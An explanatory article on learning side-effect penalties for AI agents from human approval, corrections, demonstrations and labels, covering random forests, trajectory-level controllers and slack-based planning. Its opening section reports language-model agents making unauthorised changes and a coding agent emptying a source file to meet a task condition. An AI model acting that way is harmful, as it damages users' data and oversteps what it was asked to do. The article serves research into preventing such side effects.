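# Learning side-effect penalties from approval, corrections, demonstrations and state annotations

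## Why an agent needs a separate penalty for side effects

In artificial intelligence, a negative side effect is harm that a system does while pursuing a goal because neither its instructions nor its model of the world includes a penalty for that harm. A side-effect penalty is a function that fills this gap by assigning a number to each action in each situation, higher for worse damage. The system plans using both this number and the reward for its task. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have studied how to learn such a penalty from people, who can approve or reject the system's actions, correct them, demonstrate a safe way to do the job, or label the damage.

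*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a widely used example. A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, a vase of water stands in its path, and the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot can also damage electrical sockets, walls and many other things, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause a large disruption for even a tiny gain on the task.

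Machines in ordinary use have done this kind of damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

Language-model agents, which act by issuing commands to software, have a similar problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticketing tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also made an unauthorised change. Much of that comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents completed 95% of tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. In one example, the user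 wants a script that merges one file into another and still works when run twice, and the agent meets the second condition by emptying the source file. The 37% does not estimate everyday risk, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some agent had already caused the harm.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most work on learned penalties describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment. In the box-pushing experiments in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the state records the robot's location, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of floor beneath it. In each state the agent chooses an *action*. The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability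 that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that picks an action for every state. Its value in a state is the reward it earns now plus the value of wherever it ends up next:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

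The sum runs over all possible next states. The *discount* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1 in this formulation, makes later rewards count for less. The 2022 experiments used 0.95, so a reward ten steps away counted for about 60% as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. The agent's primary task is the job people gave it, and its primary policy is the best policy for that job alone.

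An invented example makes these terms concrete. A robot has to push a box to the far side of a house as quickly as it can, and three routes lead there:

| Route | Steps | Side effect | True penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | ruins a wool rug | 10 |
| Second | 12 | soils a doormat | 5 |
| Third | 15 | none | 0 |

The robot incurs each penalty once per route, however many steps it spends on the rug or the mat, and the example ignores discounting. The penalty sizes follow the box-pushing experiments, where the penalty was 10 for severe damage and 5 for mild damage. The "true" penalties are the numbers the owner of the house would give. The robot starts without them, so its primary policy takes the direct route and ruins the rug.

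### What counts as a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired, unmodelled effects of an agent's actions beyond the intended ones. If the designer had included the rug in the reward and decided that speed was worth ruining it, the damage would be a deliberate choice. A change that nobody minds, such as a dent in the carpet that vanishes within the hour, needs no penalty.

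A function N(ζ, E) gives the probability that a side effect occurs when the agent follows a trajectory ζ, a sequence of states and actions, in an environment E. A separate function gives the penalty, which depends on both the side effect and the person's tolerance for it. Two households may assign very different penalties to a dirty rug, which is one reason a designer cannot set the penalty before the robot leaves the factory.

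That definition covers harm that builds up over a whole trajectory, but the setting in which people's feedback becomes a penalty is narrower. There, the side effect is immediate, or Markovian, meaning that it follows directly from one action in one state, so the penalty can take the form R_N(s, a). It always occurs when the agent takes that action in that state, and it leaves the agent able to finish the task. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) addresses the harder case, in which severity can depend on the entire trajectory. For example, a robot can wear a path into a lawn by crossing it forty times, even though one crossing leaves no mark and no single step causes the damage.

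The narrower setting also covers only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. The method depends on this restriction because it puts the task first and reduces damage only as far as the task allows. That priority is sensible when the risk is a damaged rug, but it would be a bad one for a machine working near someone's hands. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore rule out the approach for safety-critical harm in their 2020 survey.

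A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task without causing it, and unavoidable otherwise. The 15-step route makes all the damage in the example avoidable. If that route were blocked, some damage would be unavoidable, and a penalty could at most steer the robot over the doormat and away from the wool. The definition ignores how long a clean route takes. A clean route of 100 steps would still make the damage avoidable, although an owner may well prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long. The slack is the largest loss of task performance that the owner will accept to reduce damage.

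This approach assumes that the agent's model contains everything the task needs. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) require that a policy that is best for the task in the model also be best for the task in the real world. The model may lack details that don't affect the task, such as the damage a heavy box does to a wool rug. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) makes the same assumption for a robot arm that carries a block to a bin, past a cardboard box and a glass bowl. If the assumption fails, a side-effect penalty won't fix the problem. For example, feedback about rugs won't correct a robot's mistake about which doors are open.

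The agent must also be able to represent whatever the harm depends on. A robot that records only its location can learn to keep off one patch of floor, while a robot that records the type of floor can apply the lesson to the next rug it meets. This seems to me-

rit more doubt than the assumption about the task, because designers choose an agent's features for its job, and the type of floor is irrelevant to moving a box quickly. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the box-pushing agent's state, the agent became worse at learning to avoid damage.

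### Why not relearn the whole reward

If the reward left out the rug, an obvious remedy is to work out the right reward and replace the old one with it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and infer the true objective from that reward and the training environment it was written for. The agent then plans cautiously in new environments.

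The reasons not to relearn a deployed system's reward to account for side effects are mostly practical. Engineers have tuned and tested an autonomous vehicle's model for yielding to pedestrians and obeying traffic rules. Relearning the whole model to stop the car from splashing people at puddles may corrupt the parts that worked. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* points out that the operator would probably also have to suspend the service while testers exhaustively evaluated the new policies. A separate penalty function leaves the tested reward unchanged, so feedback about puddles cannot overwrite what the reward specifies about pedestrians.

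Keeping the penalty separate protects the task model, but it does not guarantee how the new policy will behave. If a robot switches from the 10-step route to the 15-step route, the tests of the old policy do not cover its new behaviour. For safety-critical faults, however, suspending the agent is worthwhile, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a redesigned reward the better tool.

Task reward and side effects are also measured in different units. The robot's task reward counts time, while the harm to the rug is a cleaning bill or an owner's annoyance. Adding 10 steps to a penalty of 10 assumes an exchange rate that nobody has stated. Two separate functions let each quantity keep its own scale until someone decides how to weigh them, and they let the owner see the trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives a small demonstration with language-model agents that could do favours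 for a requester that harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harmful share among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the rate at which agents granted favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, a drop that a single blended score would have hidden.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds that splitting a reward into its parts makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, go further and argue that a single number cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that building general AI on one carries unacceptable risks. The case for a side-effect penalty does not depend on these stronger claims. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* learns the penalty separately and then adds it to the task reward with fixed weights, so the robot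 still plans with a single number. People can still inspect the two parts separately and adjust the weights.

A separate penalty may also be reusable across tasks. Amodei and colleagues suggested that side effects vary less from task to task than goals do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A penalty with its own parameters could be transferred from one robot to the other without the task reward. They proposed this as a research direction and did not test it in an experiment.

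A designer could also define a separate penalty without learning it from people, as the distance between the present state and the starting state. But Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including changes that other people make. Comparing the present state with what would have happened had the agent done nothing removes part of the problem, but the agent still cannot tell good changes from bad ones. For example, ruining a rug and beating the dust out of it both change the rug, and only somebody's preferences make the first change bad and the second good.

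### From feedback to a new plan

Learning the penalty from people takes three steps:

1. The agent collects feedback about the side effects of its actions.
2. It fits a model that predicts the penalty, including for states and actions on which it has no feedback.
3. It replans, using the original task reward together with the learned penalty.

For the second step, Saisubramanian and colleagues used a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They tested the loop on the box-pushing task and a driving task with puddles, both simulated on grids of 15 by 15 cells, which are much simpler than a furnished house.

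The third step still needs the task reward. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on penalties in reinforcement learning, describes a controlled comparison in which training on a penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. The box-pushing robot could likewise keep its penalty at 0 by standing still.

People can supply the feedback in several formats. For approval, the agent presents an action in a particular state, such as pushing the box onto wool, and the person accepts or rejects it. For corrections, the person watches the agent follow its primary policy and replaces a bad action with a better one. In a demonstration, the person shows the agent a safe way to act, which the agent compares with its own policy. In ranking, the person picks the safer of two actions in the same state. In annotation, the person attaches a label, such as "severe damage", to a state, an action or a stretch of behaviour.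 The agent can translate all of this feedback into severity labels (none, mild or severe) before it fits the penalty.

Suppose the owner of the house will accept five extra steps and has so far given only one answer, which was to reject pushing the box over wool. The fitted model now predicts a high penalty for wool and, in this simple case, none for any other floor. The robot replans, finds two routes with no predicted penalty, and takes the shorter one, over the doormat. The true penalty has fallen from 10 to 5 and will stay there until someone gives the robot feedback about doormats.

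## From a person's answers to a penalty function

When the owner rejects pushing the box over wool, the answer doesn't include the number a planner needs. The agent therefore turns each answer into a label on a state-action pair and gives each label a penalty.

### Labels and penalty values

In the 2022 experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues converted approvals, corrections and demonstrations into a penalty of 0 for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty k for unacceptable ones. They set k to the largest penalty in the problem, which was 10 in both simulated tasks. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* maps every answer onto the three severity labels, with penalties of 0 for none, 5 for mild and 10 for severe.

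| Person's answer | 2022 penalty | 2026 label and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the action | 0 | none, 0 |
| Rejects the action without giving a severity | 10 | severe, 10 |
| Rejects the action and calls the damage mild | not offered | mild, 5 |
| Replaces the action with a better one | 0 for the replacement, 10 for every other action in that state | none for the replacement, severe for every other action in that state |
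| Demonstrates a different action from the agent's | 10 for the agent's action | severe, 10 for the agent's action |
| Picks the safer of two actions | not offered | none for the action picked, severe for the other |

Some of these entries are guesses. If every action in a state does damage, the person correcting the agent names the least harmful one, and the agent records it as harmless. If both actions in a ranking are safe, the person chooses between them at random, and the agent still records the action not chosen as severe.

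The designers also choose the penalty values. The simulations used the same values, 0, 5 and 10, as the true penalties, so the experiments test whether an agent can learn the right labels, but not whether an owner would consider severe damage exactly twice as bad as mild damage.

### The exact-penalty benchmark

Saisubramanian and colleagues also simulated an ideal form of feedback, which they called random queries. The agent draws state-action pairs at random, without repeats, and an oracle (a simulated person who is always right) gives the exact penalty for each. The answers contain no errors and the pairs come from the whole state space, so any avoidable damage that remains must come from too few answers or from the later fitting and planning. In the box-pushing and driving tasks, 500 answers were enough to reduce the damage substantially.

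Expecting such answers from a real owner is unrealistic, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, and people who tried would probably get some of the numbers wrong. They would have to decide, on an undefined scale, whether to assign a penalty of 4 or 6 to a soiled doormat in a part of the house the robot may never visit.

### Predicting the penalty where nobody gave an answer

A person can label only a small share of the pairs, so the agent has to predict the rest. Both studies use a random forest, in which each decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The 2022 forest averages numbers, so it can predict any penalty between 0 and k. The 2026 forest predicts one of the three labels, and the agent looks up the penalty for that label. The two methods can give different penalties when answers conflict. If a person rejected an action in three of ten states that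 look identical to the agent, averaging gives a penalty of about 3, while choosing the most common label gives 0.

The designers gave the forest a few features instead of the whole state. For box-pushing, these were whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface it is on, but not its location. For driving, they were the car's speed and the presence of puddles and pedestrians. The 2026 simulations used two or three features per task, such as whether a cell contains a vase and whether it is carpeted.

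These learning problems are very small. With two box settings and three surface types, each action has six combinations, so a few well-chosen answers could cover them all. The experiments provide little evidence about how well a forest would predict penalties in a real home with hundreds of features, where someone would also have to work out which features matter.

The agent chooses the forest's settings, such as the number of trees and how deep each one can grow, by trying random combinations and scoring each with three-fold cross-validation. It splits the labelled data into three parts, trains on two of them and measures the error on the third, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. It keeps the combination with the lowest mean squared error, the average of (predicted value − recorded value)². Cross-validation only measures agreement with the recorded labels, so if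 a label misstates what the person meant, a model that reproduces the mistake gets a better score.

*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* illustrates the process with a state that has four actions. The classifier initially predicts no damage from any of them. A person labels the third action as mildly harmful, but after one answer the classifier may still predict no damage from it. The person then rejects the first action in a similar state, without giving a severity. After retraining, the classifier predicts severe damage from the first action and mild damage from the third, although nobody has labelled the third action in that state.

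### What a single penalty value loses

Suppose the owner of the house rejects both pushing the box over wool and pushing it over the doormat. With a single value for k, the robot records a penalty of 10 for each. This causes no trouble while the clean 15-step route is open and within the slack, because the robot takes that route.

If something blocks the clean route, the other two routes have the same predicted penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues break ties in favour of the task, so the robot takes the 10-step route and ruins the rug, though the doormat route is only two steps longer. A similar problem appeared in their box-pushing experiments, where an agent that learned from strict approval (the person rejects every harmful action) did worse when some damage was unavoidable, because it could not tell mild damage from severe.

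Choosing a different k would not help. The 2022 method puts the task first and then minimises the total penalty. If every harmful action has a penalty of k, that total is k times the number of harmful actions (with later ones discounted), so any positive k leads to the same plan.

Three severity labels solve this problem when the person states the severity. When they don't, the agent records the damage as severe, which can lead to worse damage. The 2026 simulations add the task cost and the penalty with equal weights. With the right labels, the direct route totals 10 + 10 = 20 and the doormat route totals 12 + 5 = 17, so the robot goes over the doormat when the clean route is blocked. If the owner rejected the doormat without giving a severity, the doormat route totals 12 + 10 = 22, so the robot takes the direct route and ruins the rug.

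The same error could have occurred in the robot-arm study, because participants gave approvals, corrections, rankings and demonstrations, none of which let them state a severity. Under the rule in the table, the arm would have recorded every rejected action as severe, even though the task treated hitting a glass vase with a plush toy as mild and hitting it with a rigid box as severe.

### Side effects that depend on a history of actions

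Labels on single actions cannot express damage that builds up over many steps, like the path worn into the lawn. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, give the example of a self-driving car that splashes through puddles, which a user may tolerate only occasionally. In their version of box-pushing, the damage is mild if the robot dirties between 1% and 25% of the rug, and severe if it dirties more.

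Suppose the rug covers 40 cells and each dirtied cell adds a penalty of p. Dirtying 1 or 10 cells is mild, so both p and 10p must equal 5. Dirtying 11 cells is severe, so 11p must equal 10. No value of p satisfies all three conditions.

A designer could add a count of dirtied cells to the state, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that a larger state may make planning the task intractable. The problem extends beyond side effects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that most work on learning from people assumes a trajectory's value is the sum of separate rewards for its state-action pairs.

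Srivastava and colleagues instead collect severity labels for complete trajectories and use them to fit a *finite-state controller*, a small memory with a fixed number of nodes. It classifies a trajectory as follows:

1. A labelling function, which the designer supplies, turns each step into a few true-or-false facts. For the car, these are whether it is in a puddle near pedestrians, whether it is in a puddle away from them, whether it is going fast, and whether it has reached the goal.
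2. The controller moves from its current node to another, with a probability that depends on the current node and those facts.
3. At the end of the trajectory, the controller reaches a terminal node and outputs none, mild or severe.

The labels give only the final severity, so nobody knows which nodes the controller should pass through on the way. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, deals with this by alternating between two calculations. Using the current probabilities, it estimates how often the controller made each move in the labelled trajectories. It then updates the probabilities to match those estimates:

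δ(n | m, σ) = (expected moves from node m to node n on facts σ) / (expected moves out of node m on facts σ)

A similar update sets the probability of each severity label at the end. To plan, the agent combines each state with a controller node, so its policy can treat a puddle differently after many splashes than after a few. It then maximises the task reward subject to limits on side effects and task loss.

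The experiments used simulated grids of 15 by 15 cells, with 75 training trajectories for box-pushing and 300 for driving. Accuracy on separate test trajectories depended heavily on the number of nodes:

| Nodes | Box-pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
| 7 | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| 8 | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| 9 | 91.3% | 91.7% |

Srivastava and colleagues then ran each plan 10,000 times, using eight nodes for box-pushing and seven for driving. The primary policy caused severe damage in 95% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. A baseline that learned a penalty for each state-action pair from approval did little better, with severe damage in at least 94% of runs on both tasks. The plans that used a controller caused no severe damage in driving, and none in box-pushing when the slack was 20% or more of the optimal task value. At 15% slack, the method found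 no solution for box-pushing.

Memory does not explain the whole gap. The baseline also failed when each side effect followed from a single action, causing damage in 97% of box-pushing runs even with a perfect model of the penalty. It divides the slack into small allowances for each state, so it can never take a single action that uses a lot of the slack, such as wrapping the box in a protective sheet. The box-pushing test also allowed no mild or severe damage, so the agent had to keep practically all dirt off the rug, which it can do without counting cells. The driving test depends more on history, because the car can speed through puddles away from pedestrians for up to a quarter of its route before the damage counts as mild.

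### Later work on whole trajectories

Neural networks have since removed two restrictions of the 2023 method, the hand-written labelling function and the discrete grid. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, use a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of numbers updated at every step. The network learned rules such as a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps, and classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly. However, a script labelled the trajectories, and the network needed about 400,000 of them per task, far more than people could label by hand.

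People can also judge parts of a trajectory. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show the evaluator a whole trajectory and ask for feedback on segments of it, because feedback on individual states takes a lot of work to collect.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) needs far fewer labels than the 2024 network and turns each verdict on a trajectory into penalties for its individual steps. After each step, its network estimates the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. The penalty for the step is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the new estimate to the previous one. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the ratio is one third and the penalty is about 1.1. If the estimate doesn't change, the penalty is 0. These penalties can be added up, as a standard planner requires, but each one depends on the network's memory of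 earlier steps.

With 1,000 labelled trajectories per task, this method kept the average cost below the limit on all 12 simulated control tasks, while a simpler network with the same number of labels exceeded it on 10. Staying below the limit reduced the reward on some tasks. On one walking task, the agent earned about 62% of the reward of an agent that knew the true cost. Low and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels, in which an annotator marked whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled trajectories in each of three training runs, their method avoided falls more often than the two alternatives they tested.

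The newer methods cannot represent everything that the 2023 controllers could. Both networks assume that once a trajectory becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. That is true of a ruined rug, but a car that has splashed through puddles for 30% of its route so far can still finish below 25%. Both networks also learn from only two labels, acceptable and unacceptable, whereas the controllers distinguished mild damage from severe. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) lets a person assign one of several scores to a whole trajectory, which could restore those grades. It assumes that the agent already has features describing each trajectory.

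Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn a similar small, explicit memory without a labelling function. Their agent can request extensions of particular trajectories to reduce the data it needs. They demonstrate the method on grid worlds. It learns the memory that a task requires, so it would need adapting to learn a penalty for side effects.

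## Weighing the penalty against the task

With a learned penalty, the robot can predict that pushing the box over the doormat does less damage than pushing it over the wool rug. It can't tell from the penalty alone whether the owner would wait two extra steps to save the rug. A planner can handle this trade-off by limiting how much task performance it gives up, minimizing a weighted sum of steps and damage, or capping the damage.

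### Task first, with slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues plan with a *lexicographic* Markov decision process, which ranks objectives by priority. The task comes first, and the penalty only decides between policies that do equally well at it. Followed strictly, this order would have the robot ruin a rug to save one step, so the planner treats all policies whose task value is within a slack δ of the best as equally good at the task.

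Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to this kind of model. Their example was a car that can drive itself on some roads, and they allowed ten extra seconds of expected travel time so that the planner would favour those roads. Planning for side effects takes three steps:

1. The planner solves the task alone. For each state s, this gives the best achievable value, V(s). For each action a, it gives Q(s, a), the value of taking that action and then doing the task as well as possible.
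2. In each state, the planner keeps only the actions whose loss, V(s) − Q(s, a), is at most η = (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount.
3. Using only those actions, it finds the policy with the lowest total penalty.

The allowance for one action, η, is much smaller than δ. An owner would more naturally think about the whole journey, and applying the slack to whole routes, without discounting, gives these plans:

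| Slack in steps | Route | Length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | direct, over the rug | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | second, over the doormat | 12 | 5 |
| 5 or more | third, clean | 15 | 0 |

The owner can choose a slack without assigning a value to the rug. Slack also limits how much a bad penalty model can delay the task. If the random forest wrongly predicts severe damage on bare floorboards, the robot may take a detour, but a slack of five keeps that detour to at most five extra steps. This limit depends only on the task model, which the designers have already tested, and it does not apply to the damage the robot may cause.

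One drawback is that the planner will use all of the slack even for a tiny improvement. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a slack of 50% of the task value removes all damage, while a slack of 25% leaves a penalty of 3. An owner may not think removing the last 3 units of penalty is worth losing another 25% of the task value, but a planner allowed 50% slack will do it anyway.

### Estimating how much slack to allow

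An owner may not know how long a clean route would be. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest slack needed to avoid all damage:

1. Solve the task normally and record its value from the starting state.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect.
3. If the agent can still complete the task, solve it again and return the absolute difference between the two values.
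4. If the agent can no longer complete the task, return infinity.

For the three routes, the algorithm returns 15 − 10 = 5 steps. If something blocks the clean route, it returns infinity because no amount of extra time would remove all the damage, though two extra steps would still halve it, from 10 to 5. The owner therefore has to set the slack when damage is unavoidable. They also have to set it when the estimate is more than they will accept. For example, if the only clean route took 100 steps, the algorithm would return 90.

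The proof that this is the smallest sufficient slack assumes that the agent knows which actions cause damage. An agent that relies on a learned penalty can get the slack wrong. If the owner has rejected only the wool rug, the robot predicts no damage on the doormat route and estimates a slack of 2, which is too low. If the robot instead wrongly predicts damage on the clean route, the algorithm finds no clean route and returns infinity.

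When every route does damage, the owner can also change the house. In the same 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe *environment shaping*, in which the agent shares examples of its planned behaviour and a person chooses a modification, such as moving a table or removing a rug. The best modification is the one with the largest value of

reduction in penalty − cost of the modification

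If the robot would ruin the rug and the owner's effort in rolling it up counts as 2 on the penalty scale, the net gain is 10 − 2 = 8. The robot then replans, and the owner keeps the change only if the robot can still complete the task within its slack. The formula assumes that the owner's effort and the damage can be measured in the same unit. The task-first planner doesn't make that assumption about time and damage.

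### Adding steps and damage together

In a weighted sum, each route's score is steps + w × penalty, and the robot takes the route with the lowest score. The scores are 10 + 10w for the direct route, 12 + 5w for the doormat route and 15 for the clean route. The robot therefore takes the direct route when w is below 0.4, the doormat route when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the clean route when w is above 0.6.

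The weight sets how many steps a unit of penalty is worth. At w = 0.5, one unit is worth half a step, so avoiding severe damage is worth five steps. If an owner can specify this trade-off, the planner can weigh the damage prevented against the extra steps and avoid long detours for tiny improvements. But the right weight depends on the penalty scale. If the designers recorded mild and severe damage as 1 and 2 instead of 5 and 10, the thresholds would move from 0.4 and 0.6 to 2 and 3, while the recommended routes in the slack table would stay the same.

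*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* uses equal weights, so w is 1 and the robot takes the clean route. It would accept up to ten extra steps to avoid severe damage and up to five to avoid mild damage, whether or not the owner can spare the time. Labelling errors can also add up, so three false "severe" labels on the direct route could send the robot on a detour of nearly 30 steps.

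A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose the doormat route takes 13 steps instead of 12. It beats the direct route only when w is above 0.6, and beats the clean route only when w is below 0.4. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the robot never takes the doormat route. A planner with a slack of 3 or 4 would choose it.

Wray and colleagues prove that a weighted sum can fail to reproduce a lexicographic plan, but in their example different objectives come first in different states. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which no single reward number can represent a set of preferences in a Markov decision process, making a two-part reward necessary.

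The 2022 experiments included a weighted-sum baseline, adapted from earlier work that penalises deviations from a baseline state. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the deviation and reported results for the best one, 0.8. With a penalty learned from random queries, this baseline performed poorly no matter how many answers the penalty was learned from. With a perfect model of the damage, it did much better and sometimes matched the ideal agent. So a weighted sum can work well on these tasks, but the experiments don't show why it did so badly with a learned penalty.

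### Constraints on the whole journey

In a constrained problem, the planner minimises one quantity while keeping the others within fixed limits. For example, it could minimise steps subject to a limit on the penalty. With a limit of 5 it takes the doormat route, and with a limit of 0 it takes the clean one. This suits an owner who knows how much damage is too much. But if something blocks the clean route, a limit of 0 leaves the robot with no valid plan.

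The planner can instead minimise the penalty subject to a limit on steps, which applies the slack to the whole journey. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) solve the task, set the limit to the best expected task cost plus δ, and then minimise the penalty within that limit. The limit can't rule out every plan, because the policy that solved the task always satisfies it. They also argue that people sometimes find it easier to say how far a plan may fall short of the best one than to choose a fixed limit in advance.

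A standard way to solve the second problem is linear programming, which optimises a sum of variables subject to linear limits. The variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s. The program is:

minimise Σ x(s, a) × penalty(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) × steps(s, a) ≤ best task cost + δ

Further constraints make the robot start once, leave each intermediate state as often as it enters, and reach the goal. The probability of choosing an action in a state is then that action's x divided by the total x for all actions in that state.

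Those probabilities can lie between 0 and 1. With a slack of one step, the best plan for the original three routes is to toss a coin between the direct route and the doormat route. The expected length is 11 steps, and the expected penalty is 7.5, compared with 10 for the direct route. Random choice can also do better than the 13-step doormat route. Taking the direct route 40% of the time and the clean route 60% of the time has the same expected length, but an expected penalty of 4 instead of 5.

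An owner may reasonably object to a robot that ruins the rug on four trips out of ten, and the average matters very little once the rug is ruined. Miura and colleagues note that a plan without random choices can be useful when people need to interpret it, but finding the best such plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Even the version with random choices can be slow when the linear program includes every state. Miura and colleagues therefore use heuristic search, which expands only the states that promising plans could reach. On one simulated racetrack, with a slack of 1 on both higher-priority objectives, the full linear program processed 74,636 states in 813 seconds, and the fastest heuristic version generated 3,429 states in 26 seconds. In a search-and-rescue problem with about 88 million states, the full program solved none of the 30 test cases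 within an hour, while the heuristic versions solved most of them. Heuristic search was often no faster on a track where it had to expand more than half the states.

### What happens when each state gets its own allowance

The per-state rule avoids this second, larger optimisation. Wray and colleagues acknowledge that constrained processes may be more general, but their own planner took only 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as a weighted sum on ten city maps. It also has a simple guarantee. If every action loses at most η compared with the best one, the total loss is at most

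η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ

The guarantee is correct, but the rule can make the slack useless. With γ = 0.95, a route of n steps has a discounted length of (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05, which is about 8.03 for the direct route and 10.73 for the clean one. The slack-estimation algorithm therefore returns about 2.71, and the allowance for a single action is 0.05 × 2.71, or about 0.14.

At the junction where the routes split, entering the clean route loses all 2.71, or 20 times the allowance, if the robot can't turn back afterwards. If it can turn back after a step, entering still loses about 1.17, because the robot would waste two steps. Either way, the rule removes the action from the list, and the robot ruins the rug even though the owner has granted enough slack to avoid it.

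Changing the lengths of the routes doesn't help. Suppose every move succeeds and costs one step, the best route has N steps, and the clean route has D more. Then

η = γᴺ − γᴺ⁺ᴰ

Standing still for one step at the start loses γᴺ, which is always larger than η, and the loss grows as the robot gets closer to the goal. So under the rule with the estimated slack, the robot can't waste even one step and can only choose between equally short routes. The driving task has the same problem if moves always succeed. Slowing down for a puddle loses one extra unit, but η is below 1, so the car can't slow down to avoid splashing someone.

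The rule is this strict because it has to hold whichever permitted actions the planner picks. The policy depends only on the current state, so a robot that is allowed to stand still once in a state could stand still there forever. Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee and say that it can be relaxed in practice, but relaxing it risks leaving the task undone. If the allowance for each action were the full 2.71, the robot could step back and forth between two clean squares, because each step is within its allowance. If something blocked the clean route, stepping back and forth would have a penalty of 0, compared with 5 for the doormat, so a planner that minimises the penalty would never deliver the box.

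A limit on the whole journey avoids both problems. Miura and colleagues assume that a policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite task cost, so endless pacing breaks the limit, but a single detour within the slack is still allowed. They say the per-state rule overconstrains the available actions, and they cite a result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) that the rule's plans can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan. Pineda and colleagues had already converted lexicographic problems into a series of constrained ones.

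Miura and colleagues compared the two methods by varying the per-state allowance and the whole-journey slack directly. In search and rescue, the per-state rule produced sudden jumps between plans as the allowance grew, while the constrained method traded time for fuel more gradually. On one racetrack, however, the two methods' scores on the other objectives did not differ significantly, even though the per-state rule gave up no time to improve them.

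The side-effect experiments probably did not apply the rule exactly as written. Saisubramanian and colleagues state the rule in the 2020 and 2022 papers, but they solved their problems with a lexicographic variant of LAO*, a heuristic search algorithm, and do not explain how that variant applied the slack. Under the written rule, and with moves that always succeed, changing the slack could not have changed the box-pushing results, yet the penalties tended to fall as the slack increased. By contrast, the baseline that Srivastava and colleagues tested did split the slack between states, which helps explain why it failed even with a perfect penalty model.

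### Experiments with different amounts of slack

In the 2022 tests, Saisubramanian and colleagues first estimated the slack needed to avoid all damage, then gave the agent between 40% and 100% of it. They used 7,000 queries for the human feedback formats and 100 episodes for agents that learned by exploring, and averaged the results over 100 runs of each new plan. Agents with more slack generally did less damage, and their performance on the task changed only slightly.

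In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, increasing the slack did not change the results for some feedback formats. If the learned penalty does not cover the damage, the planner gains nothing by using the extra time to avoid it.

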